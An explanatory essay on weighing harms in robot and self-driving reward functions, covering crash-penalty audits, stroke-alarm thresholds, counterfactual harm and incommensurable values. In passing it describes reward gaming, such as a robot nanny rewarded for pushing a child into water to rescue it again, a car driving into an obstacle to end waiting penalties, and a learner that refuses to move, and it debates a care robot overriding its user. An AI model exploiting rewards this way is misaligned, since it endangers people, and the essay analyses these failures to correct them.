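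For the seven that scored the crash higher than staying parked, no crash rate is high enough to keep the car at home. The other two ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues could calculate an indifference point for each. They converted it into the distance a car would cover per crash:

km per crash = (L/b + ½) × length of a trip

L/b is the number of successful trips that balance one crash, and the ½ adds the distance covered before the crash. For example, if the loss from a crash is 100 times the benefit of a successful 10 km trip, the reward function breaks even at one crash every 1,005 km. To require a million kilometers between crashes, the designer would have to set the loss at about 100,000 times the benefit.

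Knox and colleagues then compared the results with an estimated crash rate for drunk teenage drivers. They took the crash rate of American 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 raises the risk. None of the nine reward functions required the car to crash less often than this, and the strictest would allow it to crash 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads, but the pattern holds without it.

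Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched how it drove, and adjusted the weights or the attributes until they were satisfied. A crash penalty chosen this way reflects how one learning algorithm behaved after a certain amount of training, as well as how bad the designers think a crash is, so it may work badly with a better algorithm or on a different road.

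Many of the rewards also mixed what the researchers wanted with hints about how to achieve it. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. Engineers call this reward shaping, and it can speed up learning. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping distinguished the hints from the real goals, so a reader can't work out the rate at which the researchers would trade a crash for a faster trip.

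### The learner that refuses to move

Small crash penalties help a car keep practicing while it learns to drive by trial and error. The car drives badly at first, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it will correctly learn that it is too dangerous to drive, stop moving, and never get the practice that would make it safe. The tea robot could have the same problem. If it scalds one drinker in 50 early in training, serving hot tea has an expected utility of about −3, and refusing is better. Lowering the scald loss to 10 would raise the value of serving to about +0.8 and keep the robot practicing, but it would also move the indifference point to a scald risk of 1 in 11.

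Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the goal with the training method. How bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, so the true penalty should stay fixed. Developers can, for example, give the car a reasonably good policy before applying the true penalty, or start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The smaller penalty is then explicitly temporary, and the final policy is trained with the real exchange rate.

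This seems right to me only if the last stage happens, and with trial-and-error tuning it is easy to skip. The penalty that got the robot moving is already in the code, and the robot's behavior in the lab may look fine with it. For the tea robot, a developer could keep the loss at 200 throughout and use cold water and a dummy drinker until spills are rare.

### Driving rewards since 2021

The audit covers papers published by 2021. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) includes later work but doesn't calculate indifference points. Most of the rewards it reviewed were plain sums that gave safety no more weight than progress, and others used weights that researchers had tuned by hand. Many applied the same penalty to every collision, whether the car scraped something at walking pace or hit a pedestrian at speed. One exception multiplied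 the penalty by 0.5 plus the square of the speed, which makes the penalty for a crash at 10 meters per second 67 times the penalty for one at 1 meter per second.

They also describe, citing Knox and colleagues, how small penalties can add up to a dangerous total. If a car loses a little reward for every moment it waits behind an obstacle, the penalty for a long enough wait exceeds the penalty for a collision, and the car gets more reward by driving into the obstacle. For a tea robot that lost 0.1 per second of delay, the total would equal the penalty for a scald after about 33 minutes.

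Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating a reward function besides the audit's manual checks, and they doubt anyone can do them all by hand for a task as complex as driving. Finding the indifference point is one of the easier checks because it requires only three totals.

Newer papers show some progress. The reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) accounts for risk before a collision happens, and it cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from 61.9% to 38.8%, which is still far too high for a passenger car. Researchers also still pick some penalties by hand. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), for example, describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen" to be a strong deterrent.

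*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic check. It measures how closely a reward function's ranking of options matches a person's, where each option is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For the tea robot, a designer could ask whether the drinker would prefer no tea or hot tea with a 1 in 500 chance of a scald. People who misunderstand small probabilities will give misleading answers, which make the measure less reliable.

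### Who sets the rate

All these methods require someone to answer questions, and the answers may depend on who is asked. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents as stakeholders in how a car drives, and note that their interests vary from place to place. A household robot has fewer stakeholders, but they can still disagree. For example, the resident wants her tea, the manufacturer wants to avoid a lawsuit, and a relative who bought the robot may care mostly about avoiding accidents.

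*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports an online poll about a sharper conflict, run by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too unwell to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has told her to stop drinking, but she orders her care robot to bring her a drink. In a second case, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has had a stroke and asks his robot for junk food against his doctor's advice.

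The poll had 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey said that someone else's robot never should. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. The poll wasn't representative, and its respondents were presumably more interested in robots than most people. But it suggests that opinions about the exchange rate are unstable, since many people let ownership change their answer without believing that it should.

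Emma and her doctor may agree about what the drink will do to her liver but still disagree about what to do, because she values the drink highly and he gives it little or no value. The philosopher Jason Millar discusses a similar case, in which a care robot looks after an alcoholic woman at home. He objects to designers settling such questions in ways that override the user's values without good reason. Some of the poll's respondents proposed compromises. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another suggested that the patient and doctor program it together.

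Owning a robot is a poor basis for deciding how to value someone else's injuries. An insurer that owned the tea robot would pay for burns but get nothing from the tea, so its b and its indifference point would both be 0, and its robot would refuse to serve tea if there were any risk of a burn. The owner has a fair claim to decide how much wear on the robot or mess on the carpet is acceptable, but the resident gets the tea and bears the risk of being scalded.

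When the same competent adult bears the risk of harm and gets the task's benefit, there is a strong case for using her exchange rate. She could state it by answering questions about gambles, or the robot could infer it from her behavior, though behavior is limited evidence. If she pours her own hot tea at a 1 in 1,000 risk of a scald, the robot can infer only that she values avoiding a scald at no more than 999 cups, and not even that if she doesn't know how often people scald themselves. Wage studies have the same weakness. A designer should therefore tell her the risk before asking for her rate, and provide a default for people who don't want to choose. Emma's case is harder because addiction may distort the preference the robot would follow.

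The resident's rate shouldn't decide how much danger she can impose on others. A regulator could set a minimum loss for injuries to anyone other than the person who asked for the task, using the Department of Transportation's rules as a model. The department values every prevented death equally, whatever the victim's age or income. It makes no adjustment for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, though analysts must point out when a decision particularly affects them. Suppose the minimum for a scald is 2,000 cups and the resident has chosen 200 for herself. The robot may serve her hot tea at a risk of 1 in 1,000, but it may not carry the cup past a toddler at the same risk, because the expected loss of two cups outweighs the one cup she gets.

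## Harm the robot causes and harm it fails to prevent

A robot's decision model also has to account for harm the robot fails to prevent. If the resident has a stroke while the robot is mopping the hall and it doesn't call for help, she may lose the use of an arm that quick treatment would have saved. The robot didn't cause the stroke, but its model still needs a value for that outcome and a rule for when to call.

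### When to call for help

The robot can't be sure that a stroke is happening. It has a probability p, which might come from a network like the Utilibot's, and it can either call an ambulance or wait. A call when nothing is wrong has a cost C, which covers the fright, the bother and the crew's wasted trip. A call during a stroke avoids a loss B, the difference between a stroke that doctors treat late and one that they treat promptly. Calling is better when

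p × B > (1 − p) × C

and rearranging this gives the alarm threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

If C is 1 and B is 1,000, for example, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The robot should therefore call even if it is 99.8% sure that the resident is fine.

B includes only the loss that a call prevents. If an ambulance crew could do nothing for strokes, B would be 0 and the robot would have no reason to call, however severe the stroke. So a designer can't just copy the health utility of a stroke into the formula. A major stroke that lowers someone's health utility by 0.70 for ten years causes a loss of 7 QALYs. If prompt care prevents a fifth of that loss on average (an invented share), B is 1.4 QALYs, or about 511 days of full health. If a false alarm is as bad as losing two hours of full health, B is about 6,100 times C and the threshold falls to 0.016%.

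Low thresholds produce many false alarms because strokes are rare. Suppose the resident has a stroke once in 10,000 days, and the robot's daily check detects 90% of strokes but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, about 27 years, the robot makes an average of 0.9 true calls and 100 false ones. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a stroke is 0.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 0.9%. That is still well above the 0.1% threshold, so the robot should call. With C at 1 and B at 1,000, the true calls add 900 units of utility and the false ones subtract 100.

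This assumes that the resident tolerates an ambulance at her door every three or four months. Suppose instead that each false alarm has a 10% chance of making her switch the robot off permanently. The table compares the sensitive detector with a stricter one that detects fewer strokes. All the figures are invented.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes detected | 90% | 60% |
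| False alarms per day | 1% | 0.05% |
| Net value over 10,000 days if she never switches it off | 800 | 595 |
| Net value if each false alarm has a 10% chance of making her switch it off | 80 | 468 |

The robot with the sensitive detector runs for about 1,000 days on average before she turns it off, so it is off for most of the time when a stroke could happen. The strict detector, which misses four strokes in ten, is now the better choice. The alarm threshold leads to the same choice once C includes the lost protection. Early on, C is 1 for the disturbance plus a tenth of the 468 she would lose by switching the robot off, or about 48 in total, which raises the threshold to about 4.6%. The chance of a stroke is 0.9% after an alarm from the sensitive detector, which is now too low to justify a call, and about 11% after an alarm from the strict one, which is still high enough.

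A similar problem in hospitals is known as alarm fatigue. Staff who hear many needless alarms start to ignore or silence them. Research on rare events suggests why a resident might do the same. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) cites findings that people tend to give rare dangers too little weight when they judge from their own experience, though a recent bad experience can reverse this. A resident who has had forty false calls and no stroke will probably expect the next call to be false too. She will usually be right, which makes it harder to persuade her to leave the robot on. The 10% in the table is a guess, which a manufacturer could replace with data on how often owners disable the alarm and what happened just before.

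The robot can also ask the resident how she feels before it calls anyone. A question burdens her much less than an ambulance call, so a lower probability of stroke justifies it, and her answer may change that probability a lot. In the invented Utilibot figures, a suspicious heart trace alone meant a 0.8% chance of a stroke, but a suspicious trace with numbness meant 44%. If she doesn't answer, the robot should treat her silence as evidence too, because a stroke can take away speech.

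### The aspirin

Cloos called the aspirin and oxygen that the Utilibot gives during a stroke "non-threatening". He relied on a 1997 manual of cardiac life support for the aspirin, writing that 160 to 325 mg greatly reduces the risk of "reinfarction" and death in someone having a stroke.

Aspirin is common first aid for a heart attack, but it makes bleeding harder to stop, and a stroke can come from a burst artery as well as a blocked one. The two kinds of stroke can have the same outward signs, and none of the Utilibot's sensors can image the brain. Doctors therefore normally use a brain scan to rule out a bleed before giving aspirin. A stroke can also make swallowing difficult, so the user could choke on the tablet.

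Suppose 15% of strokes are bleeds. Giving aspirin at home is then worthwhile only if the average benefit to someone with a blocked artery is more than about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85) of the average harm to someone with a bleed. The robot should count only the benefit of taking aspirin an hour or two earlier, because the patient could still get it after the scan.

Cloos's response combines a phone call, aspirin and oxygen, which makes it easy to miss that each action needs its own estimate of harm and its own threshold. At a 0.9% chance of a stroke, a phone call may be right, but more than 99 of every 100 people who took the aspirin would not be having a stroke. Oxygen is easier to handle because the robot reads the user's blood oxygen and can give the mask only to people whose level has dropped.

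If the robot gives aspirin and the resident dies of a bleed, it has helped cause her death, whereas if it calls nobody and she dies of a blocked artery, it has failed to prevent it. An expected utility calculation that scores only her death treats these as equally bad. Cloos wanted the robot to take inaction seriously too, and wrote that it should not miss a chance to preserve life. But many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and a designer who agrees has to build that difference into the model.

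### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to distinguish harm an agent causes from harm it fails to prevent. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so a doctor who considers only survival has no reason to prefer one. Yet doctors favor treatment 1 because the treatment itself doesn't kill anyone.

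Their definition follows a common view in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply it, the designer chooses a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the robot takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over each outcome y* that the default action might have produced instead. For each one, the robot works out how much better off the person would have been, counts zero if they would have been no better off, and averages the results by probability. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. To judge an action in advance, the robot averages again over the outcomes it might have.

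Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. It saves 80% of the half who would have died, for a benefit of 0.4. Treatment 1 saves 60% of that half, for a benefit of 0.3, and harms nobody. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the improvement over the 50% survival rate without treatment.

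Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility minus that of the default action always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore gives harm no more weight than an equal amount of benefit. If one action has K more expected benefit than another and also K more expected harm, the robot ranks them equally. It would kill one patient who was going to recover in order to save one who was going to die.

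To make the robot averse to harm, they subtract an extra penalty:

V = U − λh

Here λ is the robot's harm aversion. The robot needs 1 + λ units of benefit to offset one unit of harm, so at λ = 0 it maximizes expected utility as before, and at λ = 1 it needs two units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 drops to 0.7. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 remains better than no treatment until λ reaches 3.

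In the original tea example, with refusing as the default, raising λ has the same effect as assigning a larger loss to a scald. Nobody gets scalded unless the robot serves tea, so the robot causes every scald. A robot with a λ slightly above 1 would serve the tea lukewarm, as would a robot with a λ of 0 and a scald loss of just over 400. Harm aversion differs from a larger loss only when the person might be hurt even if the robot refuses.

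Richens and colleagues illustrate this with an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market and expects to get back $100 on average, give or take about $100. Her software assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variability, never chooses the extra $10, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty counts all the variability, even though much of it comes from the market and not the assistant's actions, so the assistant prefers to shrink or cancel her investment. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return. Depending on λ, it either changes the size of her stake or takes the $10.

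They also tried the method on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, built from clinical trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. Setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. In the model, a dose slightly below 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. Near 19.3 mg, a patient gains very little from each extra milligram, while the chance of ending up worse than with no drug keeps rising.

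A designer could get the same result more simply by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but only until the facts change. If treatment 1 became the one that killed people, the robot would still avoid treatment 2 and so choose the more harmful option. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, and the robot has at least two actions besides the default, then any fixed scoring of actions and outcomes will favor a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the robot retrains. Maximizing expected V avoids such actions in every environment. The proof shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely a household robot is to meet one.

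### What the robot should have done instead

Whether ignoring a stroke counts as harm depends on the default action the designer chooses. If the default is to do nothing, a robot that ignores a stroke has followed the default, so its counterfactual harm is 0. If the default is to call an ambulance, as a competent carer would, ignoring the stroke causes a harm of 1,000 in the earlier example. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default open, and they suggest comparing a negligent doctor's decision with standard medical practice.

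Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, raise a similar doubt about medicine. Some patients would die only if treated, and others would die only if left untreated. A doctor saves a life by withholding treatment from a patient in the first group or by treating a patient in the second. Counting it as worse to treat the first patient than to leave the second untreated requires classifying one option as "doing" something and the other as not. That distinction may be natural when the choice is between a pill and no pill, but it is much less natural when the choice is between two accepted treatments.

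Beckers and colleagues object more directly that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. If an action caused outcome o when an alternative would have led to a better outcome o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and if several alternatives would have been better, the largest figure counts. The minimum in the formula keeps people from being blamed for failing to do the impossible. In one of their examples, Alice has eaten a $100 meal, the customary tip is $20, and she has only $5 in cash. If she leaves the $5, she hasn't harmed the waiter. If she leaves $1, she has harmed him by $4.

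They apply this to the two treatments, with a cure as the default utility because such good treatments exist. Treatment 2 now harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment caused their deaths. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. The table adds a figure for no treatment, calculated the same way and assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent.

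| Option | Patients who survive | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' measure | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues say that the no-treatment default would make a doctor prefer no treatment to treatment 2. That follows if the doctor only minimizes harm. But Richens and colleagues also count survival, so under their rule the doctor prefers no treatment to treatment 2 only when λ is above 3.

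Using a default utility also creates difficulties. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a patient can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, worth 0.5, or have an operation that either cures her, worth 1, or kills her, worth 0. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm equal to its risk of death, so the operation is less harmful whenever that risk is below 50%. If she has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm. A doctor who minimizes harm would then refuse to operate even if the risk of death were one in a billion, because benefits above the default don't count. Beckers and colleagues think it reasonable not to risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. That caution is surely excessive when the risk is one in a billion, and a robot would need to count benefits as well.

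They also use defaults to deal with a well-known objection to adding up utilities, which is that it would have a hospital kill a healthy passerby, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients are dying, so leaving Billy alone harms nobody only if the patients' default already includes dying of their illnesses. If the robot's default for the resident likewise included the natural course of her illness, the missed stroke would again count as harmless. The hospital and the robot need different defaults, apparently because Billy has a right to his organs, while nobody has a right to keep the robot away from the telephone. The designer has to make that judgment before applying the formula.

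### Playing Russian roulette

Some statisticians think it is incoherent to give extra weight to caused harm. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone has to play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, so anyone who wants to live should choose the second.

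Suppose the player scores each gun by the lives it saves that the other would have taken, but gives only half credit for lives saved by the second gun. The first gun kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. If their results are independent, the probability that only the first would kill is 1/6 × 6/7, or 1/7, so the second gun scores 1/14 after the half credit. The probability that only the second would kill is 1/7 × 5/6, or 5/42, which is the first gun's score. Since 5/42 is more than 1/14, the player picks the first gun, even though it is deadlier.

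The tea robot can make the same kind of choice. Suppose the resident makes her own hot tea when the robot leaves her alone, and scalds herself once in 500 cups, while the robot would scald her once in 1,000. With the same utilities as before, her own tea has an expected utility of 0.598 and the robot's has 0.799. But almost all the robot's scalds would happen on occasions when she would not have scalded herself, so if the default is to leave her alone, serving has an expected harm of about 0.2. With a λ of 1.1, serving scores about 0.578, which is less than 0.598, so the robot lets her make her own tea even though this doubles her risk of a scald.

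Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can be sensible elsewhere, such as when a judge must either release a defendant or demand cash bail. With the roulette figures, bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases and cause a new arrest in 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm might give the 12% more weight and release the defendant, even though bail would lower the overall rate of new arrests.

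They also address the charge that such preferences break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. Someone who prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to pay more will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each time with a 5 in 9 chance of doing better. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Someone with them might pay a little for each swap and end up with the lottery they started with.

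Koch and colleagues attribute the circle to comparing lotteries only by what they pay. They instead define an outcome as the chosen action together with what would have happened under every available action. "Winning 4 when the other lottery would have paid 1" and "winning 4 when it would have paid 6" are then different outcomes. They prove that preferences over gambles on these outcomes satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function that depends on both actual and counterfactual results can represent them. The three choices no longer conflict, because each involves a different pair of lotteries.

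A robot that evaluates its options against one fixed list also ranks them without cycles, but its preference between two options can depend on a third. Adding lukewarm tea to the list might change whether the robot prefers hot tea to refusing, even though neither of those options has changed. Some designers will find that unacceptable in a machine whose behavior they have to predict.

Koch and colleagues' proof rebuts the charge of incoherence, but it gives no reason to set λ above 0. The resident's own preference would be a reason. A designer could ask whether she would rather have the robot pour her tea at a 1 in 1,000 risk or pour it herself at a 1 in 500 risk. If she chooses the robot, her λ is below about 1. If she would rather pour it herself, the robot has some basis for holding back, although she may simply enjoy making tea.

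### What nobody can observe

Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure. A trial can show that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones survive, but nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without treatment. Those survival rates are compatible with a treatment that harms nobody and with one that harms 20% of patients. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce the same survival rates in a trial, so a doctor needs to know how they work to tell them apart. The harm estimates for aripiprazole likewise depend on the model's assumptions about how one patient would respond to different doses.

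Sarvet and Stensrud note that researchers can sometimes narrow the range by combining a trial with records of patients who chose their own treatment. They also describe a definition that avoids the problem. Under "interventionist harm", a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what is known about similar patients. Treatment 2 then harms nobody compared with no treatment, because it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. They argue that this definition fits modern medical ethics, in which doctors are judged by whether they took due care rather than by what would have happened to each patient otherwise. For a robot, avoiding interventionist harm amounts to maximizing expected utility.

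Koch and colleagues show that trial data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each action. With two options, any utility of this form leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility, such as one that scores a death after treatment as worse than a death without it. With three or more, it can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would. A designer who wants to penalize only the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived has to add assumptions about causes.

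It is sometimes easier to tell whether a household robot caused harm than whether a doctor did. If the robot drops a hot drink and scalds the resident's hand, we know without a trial that her hand would otherwise have been fine. If it gives her aspirin during a stroke and she dies, even an expert may be unable to tell whether she would have lived without the aspirin. A penalty on caused harm will therefore be easiest to calculate for spills, falls and collisions, and least reliable for medical decisions.

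### Pushing a child into a lake

A badly designed utility function can even reward a robot for creating danger. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that can rescue a child from the water. A rescued child is worth +0.5 and a child in the water −0.2, since the child gets wet but may not drown. If the robot adds up these values, one rescue totals 0.3, and pushing the child back in for a second rescue raises the total to 0.6. Each repetition adds another 0.3, so a robot that is confident in its swimming has a reason to keep pushing the child in.

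Harm aversion doesn't fix this. If the model assigns 0 to leaving the child safely on the bank, it scores the outcome 0.3 higher when the robot pushes the child in and pulls them out, so the harm penalty doesn't apply.

Averaging instead of summing removes the reward for repetition but doesn't discourage repetition. One rescue averages 0.15, and so does a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. Yun and colleagues therefore score whole sequences of events to reflect the robot's responsibility for them. They list properties that such a score might have. For example, later good deeds should not let a bad sequence overtake one that was already at least as good, and a sequence with only one state should score 0, since the robot hasn't yet done anything.

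| Sequence | Average | First responsibility score | Second responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the water | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Child in the water, then rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Child in the water, then the robot goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Rescued, then pushed in again | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Rescued, pushed in again, then rescued again | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Under both responsibility scores, the robot loses points for the push, and a second rescue doesn't restore them. A rescue doesn't add points either, because a child still in the water scores the same as a child on the bank, both at the start and after the push. The robot loses points for going home, but it scores no better by rescuing the child than by stopping where it is. Yun and colleagues conclude that responsibility is hard to capture with ordinary utilities and that the problem needs more research.

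Much of the trouble in this case comes from the +0.5, which values a rescued child above one who was never in danger, a ranking parents would reject. Suppose the values are instead 0 for a child who stays dry, −0.2 for one who gets wet and −1,000 for one who drowns. A robot that adds up values will still jump in to prevent a drowning, but pushing a child in can only lower its total.

The Utilibot needs the same correction. Cloos gave it a high reward for reaching the telephone during a stroke. A robot that could earn this reward only when its user was ill would have a reason not to remind her to take her blood pressure pills. The designer can avoid this by scoring an untreated stroke at −1,500, a promptly treated one at −500, a false alarm at −1 and an ordinary day at 0. The robot then never scores higher because its user had a stroke, but calling during one still raises its score by 1,000,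 and the alarm threshold is still about 0.1%.

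## Whether harms and conveniences can share one scale

On the corrected values, an untreated stroke is 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Some people would reject any such ratio. They might mean that a stroke and a nuisance have no common unit, so nobody can say how many times worse a stroke is. They might mean that nobody can compare the two at all. Or they might think a stroke is so plainly worse that nobody should accept one in exchange for convenience. These objections are easy to confuse, but they challenge different parts of the robot's decision model.

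### No common unit

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit and "incomparable" for things that nobody can rank. Someone may be sure that a broken hip is worse than cold tea without knowing whether it is a thousand times worse or a million. Chang traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer, and mathematicians now put both lengths on the scale of real numbers.

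A robot that has to weigh probabilities needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses a person's preferences between gambles to put a cup of tea and a scald on one numerical scale, without assuming that they share some ingredient, such as pleasure. The method fails only if the person's preferences violate one of the axioms, for example because she can't compare some options (completeness) or because she wouldn't accept any risk of a scald, however small, to get the tea (continuity).

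Some philosophers object that a common unit would distort people's feelings. If one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach vacation, parents' attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree. That is a good reason for parents not to value their children in dollars. A robot does not grieve, though, and its utilities only have to guide its choices. Even Aristotle, who denied that money could measure everything of value, hinted that a stipulated currency might be good enough for practical purposes.

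### The warm towel

Suppose the resident can bathe alone, which is private but riskier, or with the robot beside her, which is safer but embarrassing. She has thought about it and finds neither option better, so a designer might give both a utility of 10. If the supervised bath also comes with a warm towel worth 0.1, its utility rises to 10.1 and the robot chooses it. She would find this ridiculous, because the towel makes the supervised bath nicer but doesn't settle whether she would rather have safety or privacy.

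The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the small-improvement argument in general form. In it, A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, so A and B aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career wouldn't decide the matter.

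Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite fact about which bath is better. Others think that one bath is better, or the two are equal, and she just can't tell. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If the supervised bath were made slightly colder again and again, it would eventually be clearly worse than bathing alone, and therefore comparable to it. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't make the difference between comparable and incomparable, so the original baths must have been comparable too. A defender of vagueness can reply that many small changes can add up to a difference that no single one makes, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

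The robot's utilities should represent the resident's judgments, which may not rank every pair of options. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that if preferences are only patterns of choice, they are automatically complete, because a choice must be made. One way to model a gap in the resident's judgments is to store a range of utilities. If bathing alone is worth anywhere from 7 to 13, a supervised bath at 10.1 is still inside the range, so the robot asks her which she wants.

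Without such a rule, a robot that may pick either of two options when neither is better could leave her worse off. It could swap a supervised bath with a towel for a bath alone, then swap that for a supervised bath without the towel. Each swap is allowed, but she ends up without the towel. Broome's remedy for people is to stick to their earlier choice unless they disown it. A robot can do this by storing her answer and following it until she changes it.

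Caspar Hare raises another problem, which involves chance. Suppose a nurse has arranged a supervised bath for either Monday or Tuesday and a bath alone for the other day, and the robot has to choose a day without knowing which is which. Monday is better on the odds, because it offers the same chance of each kind of bath plus a warm towel. But comparing the days case by case gives no reason to prefer Monday, because whichever bath falls on that day, a towel doesn't make it better than the other. The robot should probably choose Monday anyway, because nothing counts in favor of Tuesday.

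### Things people won't sell

Gaps like these arise when both options matter a lot. Few people have trouble comparing a broken hip with a warm towel, so someone who objects to putting them on one scale probably does so for a different reason.

Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that companionship and money are incomparable, and that people must see them this way to have such a relationship. He denies that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that if two things are incomparable, neither ranks above the other, yet someone who would never sell a friendship for money might gladly pay money to gain one. She calls this "emphatic comparability". Her account fits household injuries better than Raz's does, since a person who is outraged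 by measuring a stroke in cups of tea has no doubt that the stroke matters more.

A stronger view is that some goods trump others, so that any amount of one outranks any amount of the other. On this view, no quantity of chocolate could be worth the use of a little finger. A milder version applies only above a threshold, such as the use of a big toe. Chang doubts that values can be ranked in the abstract like this. An emergency-room doctor could save more lives by working 20 hours a day, but if she works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, she is balancing the things that matter in her own life, not misjudging the value of life.

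### Whether any risk is small enough

If avoiding death always took priority over convenience, the continuity axiom would fail, because no risk of death would be small enough to accept for a minor gain. The Department of Transportation instead values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which justifies accepting a risk of death of up to about 1 in 1.4 million for a gain of $10.

The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* makes the axiom look silly by pointing out that it requires someone who prefers green socks to red ones to be willing to give up some small, real chance of immortality to get them. The post denies that rationality requires this. In a more sober version of the example, someone with an excellent life has almost nothing to gain and everything to lose by risking that life for one more dollar.

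Defenders of a single scale point out that people cross streets to pick up dropped $10 bills. Critics can reply that someone who crosses without thinking about cars hasn't endorsed trading safety for money, and that staying on the sidewalk isn't perfectly safe either. But crossing presumably adds a little risk, and few people would stay put if reminded of it.

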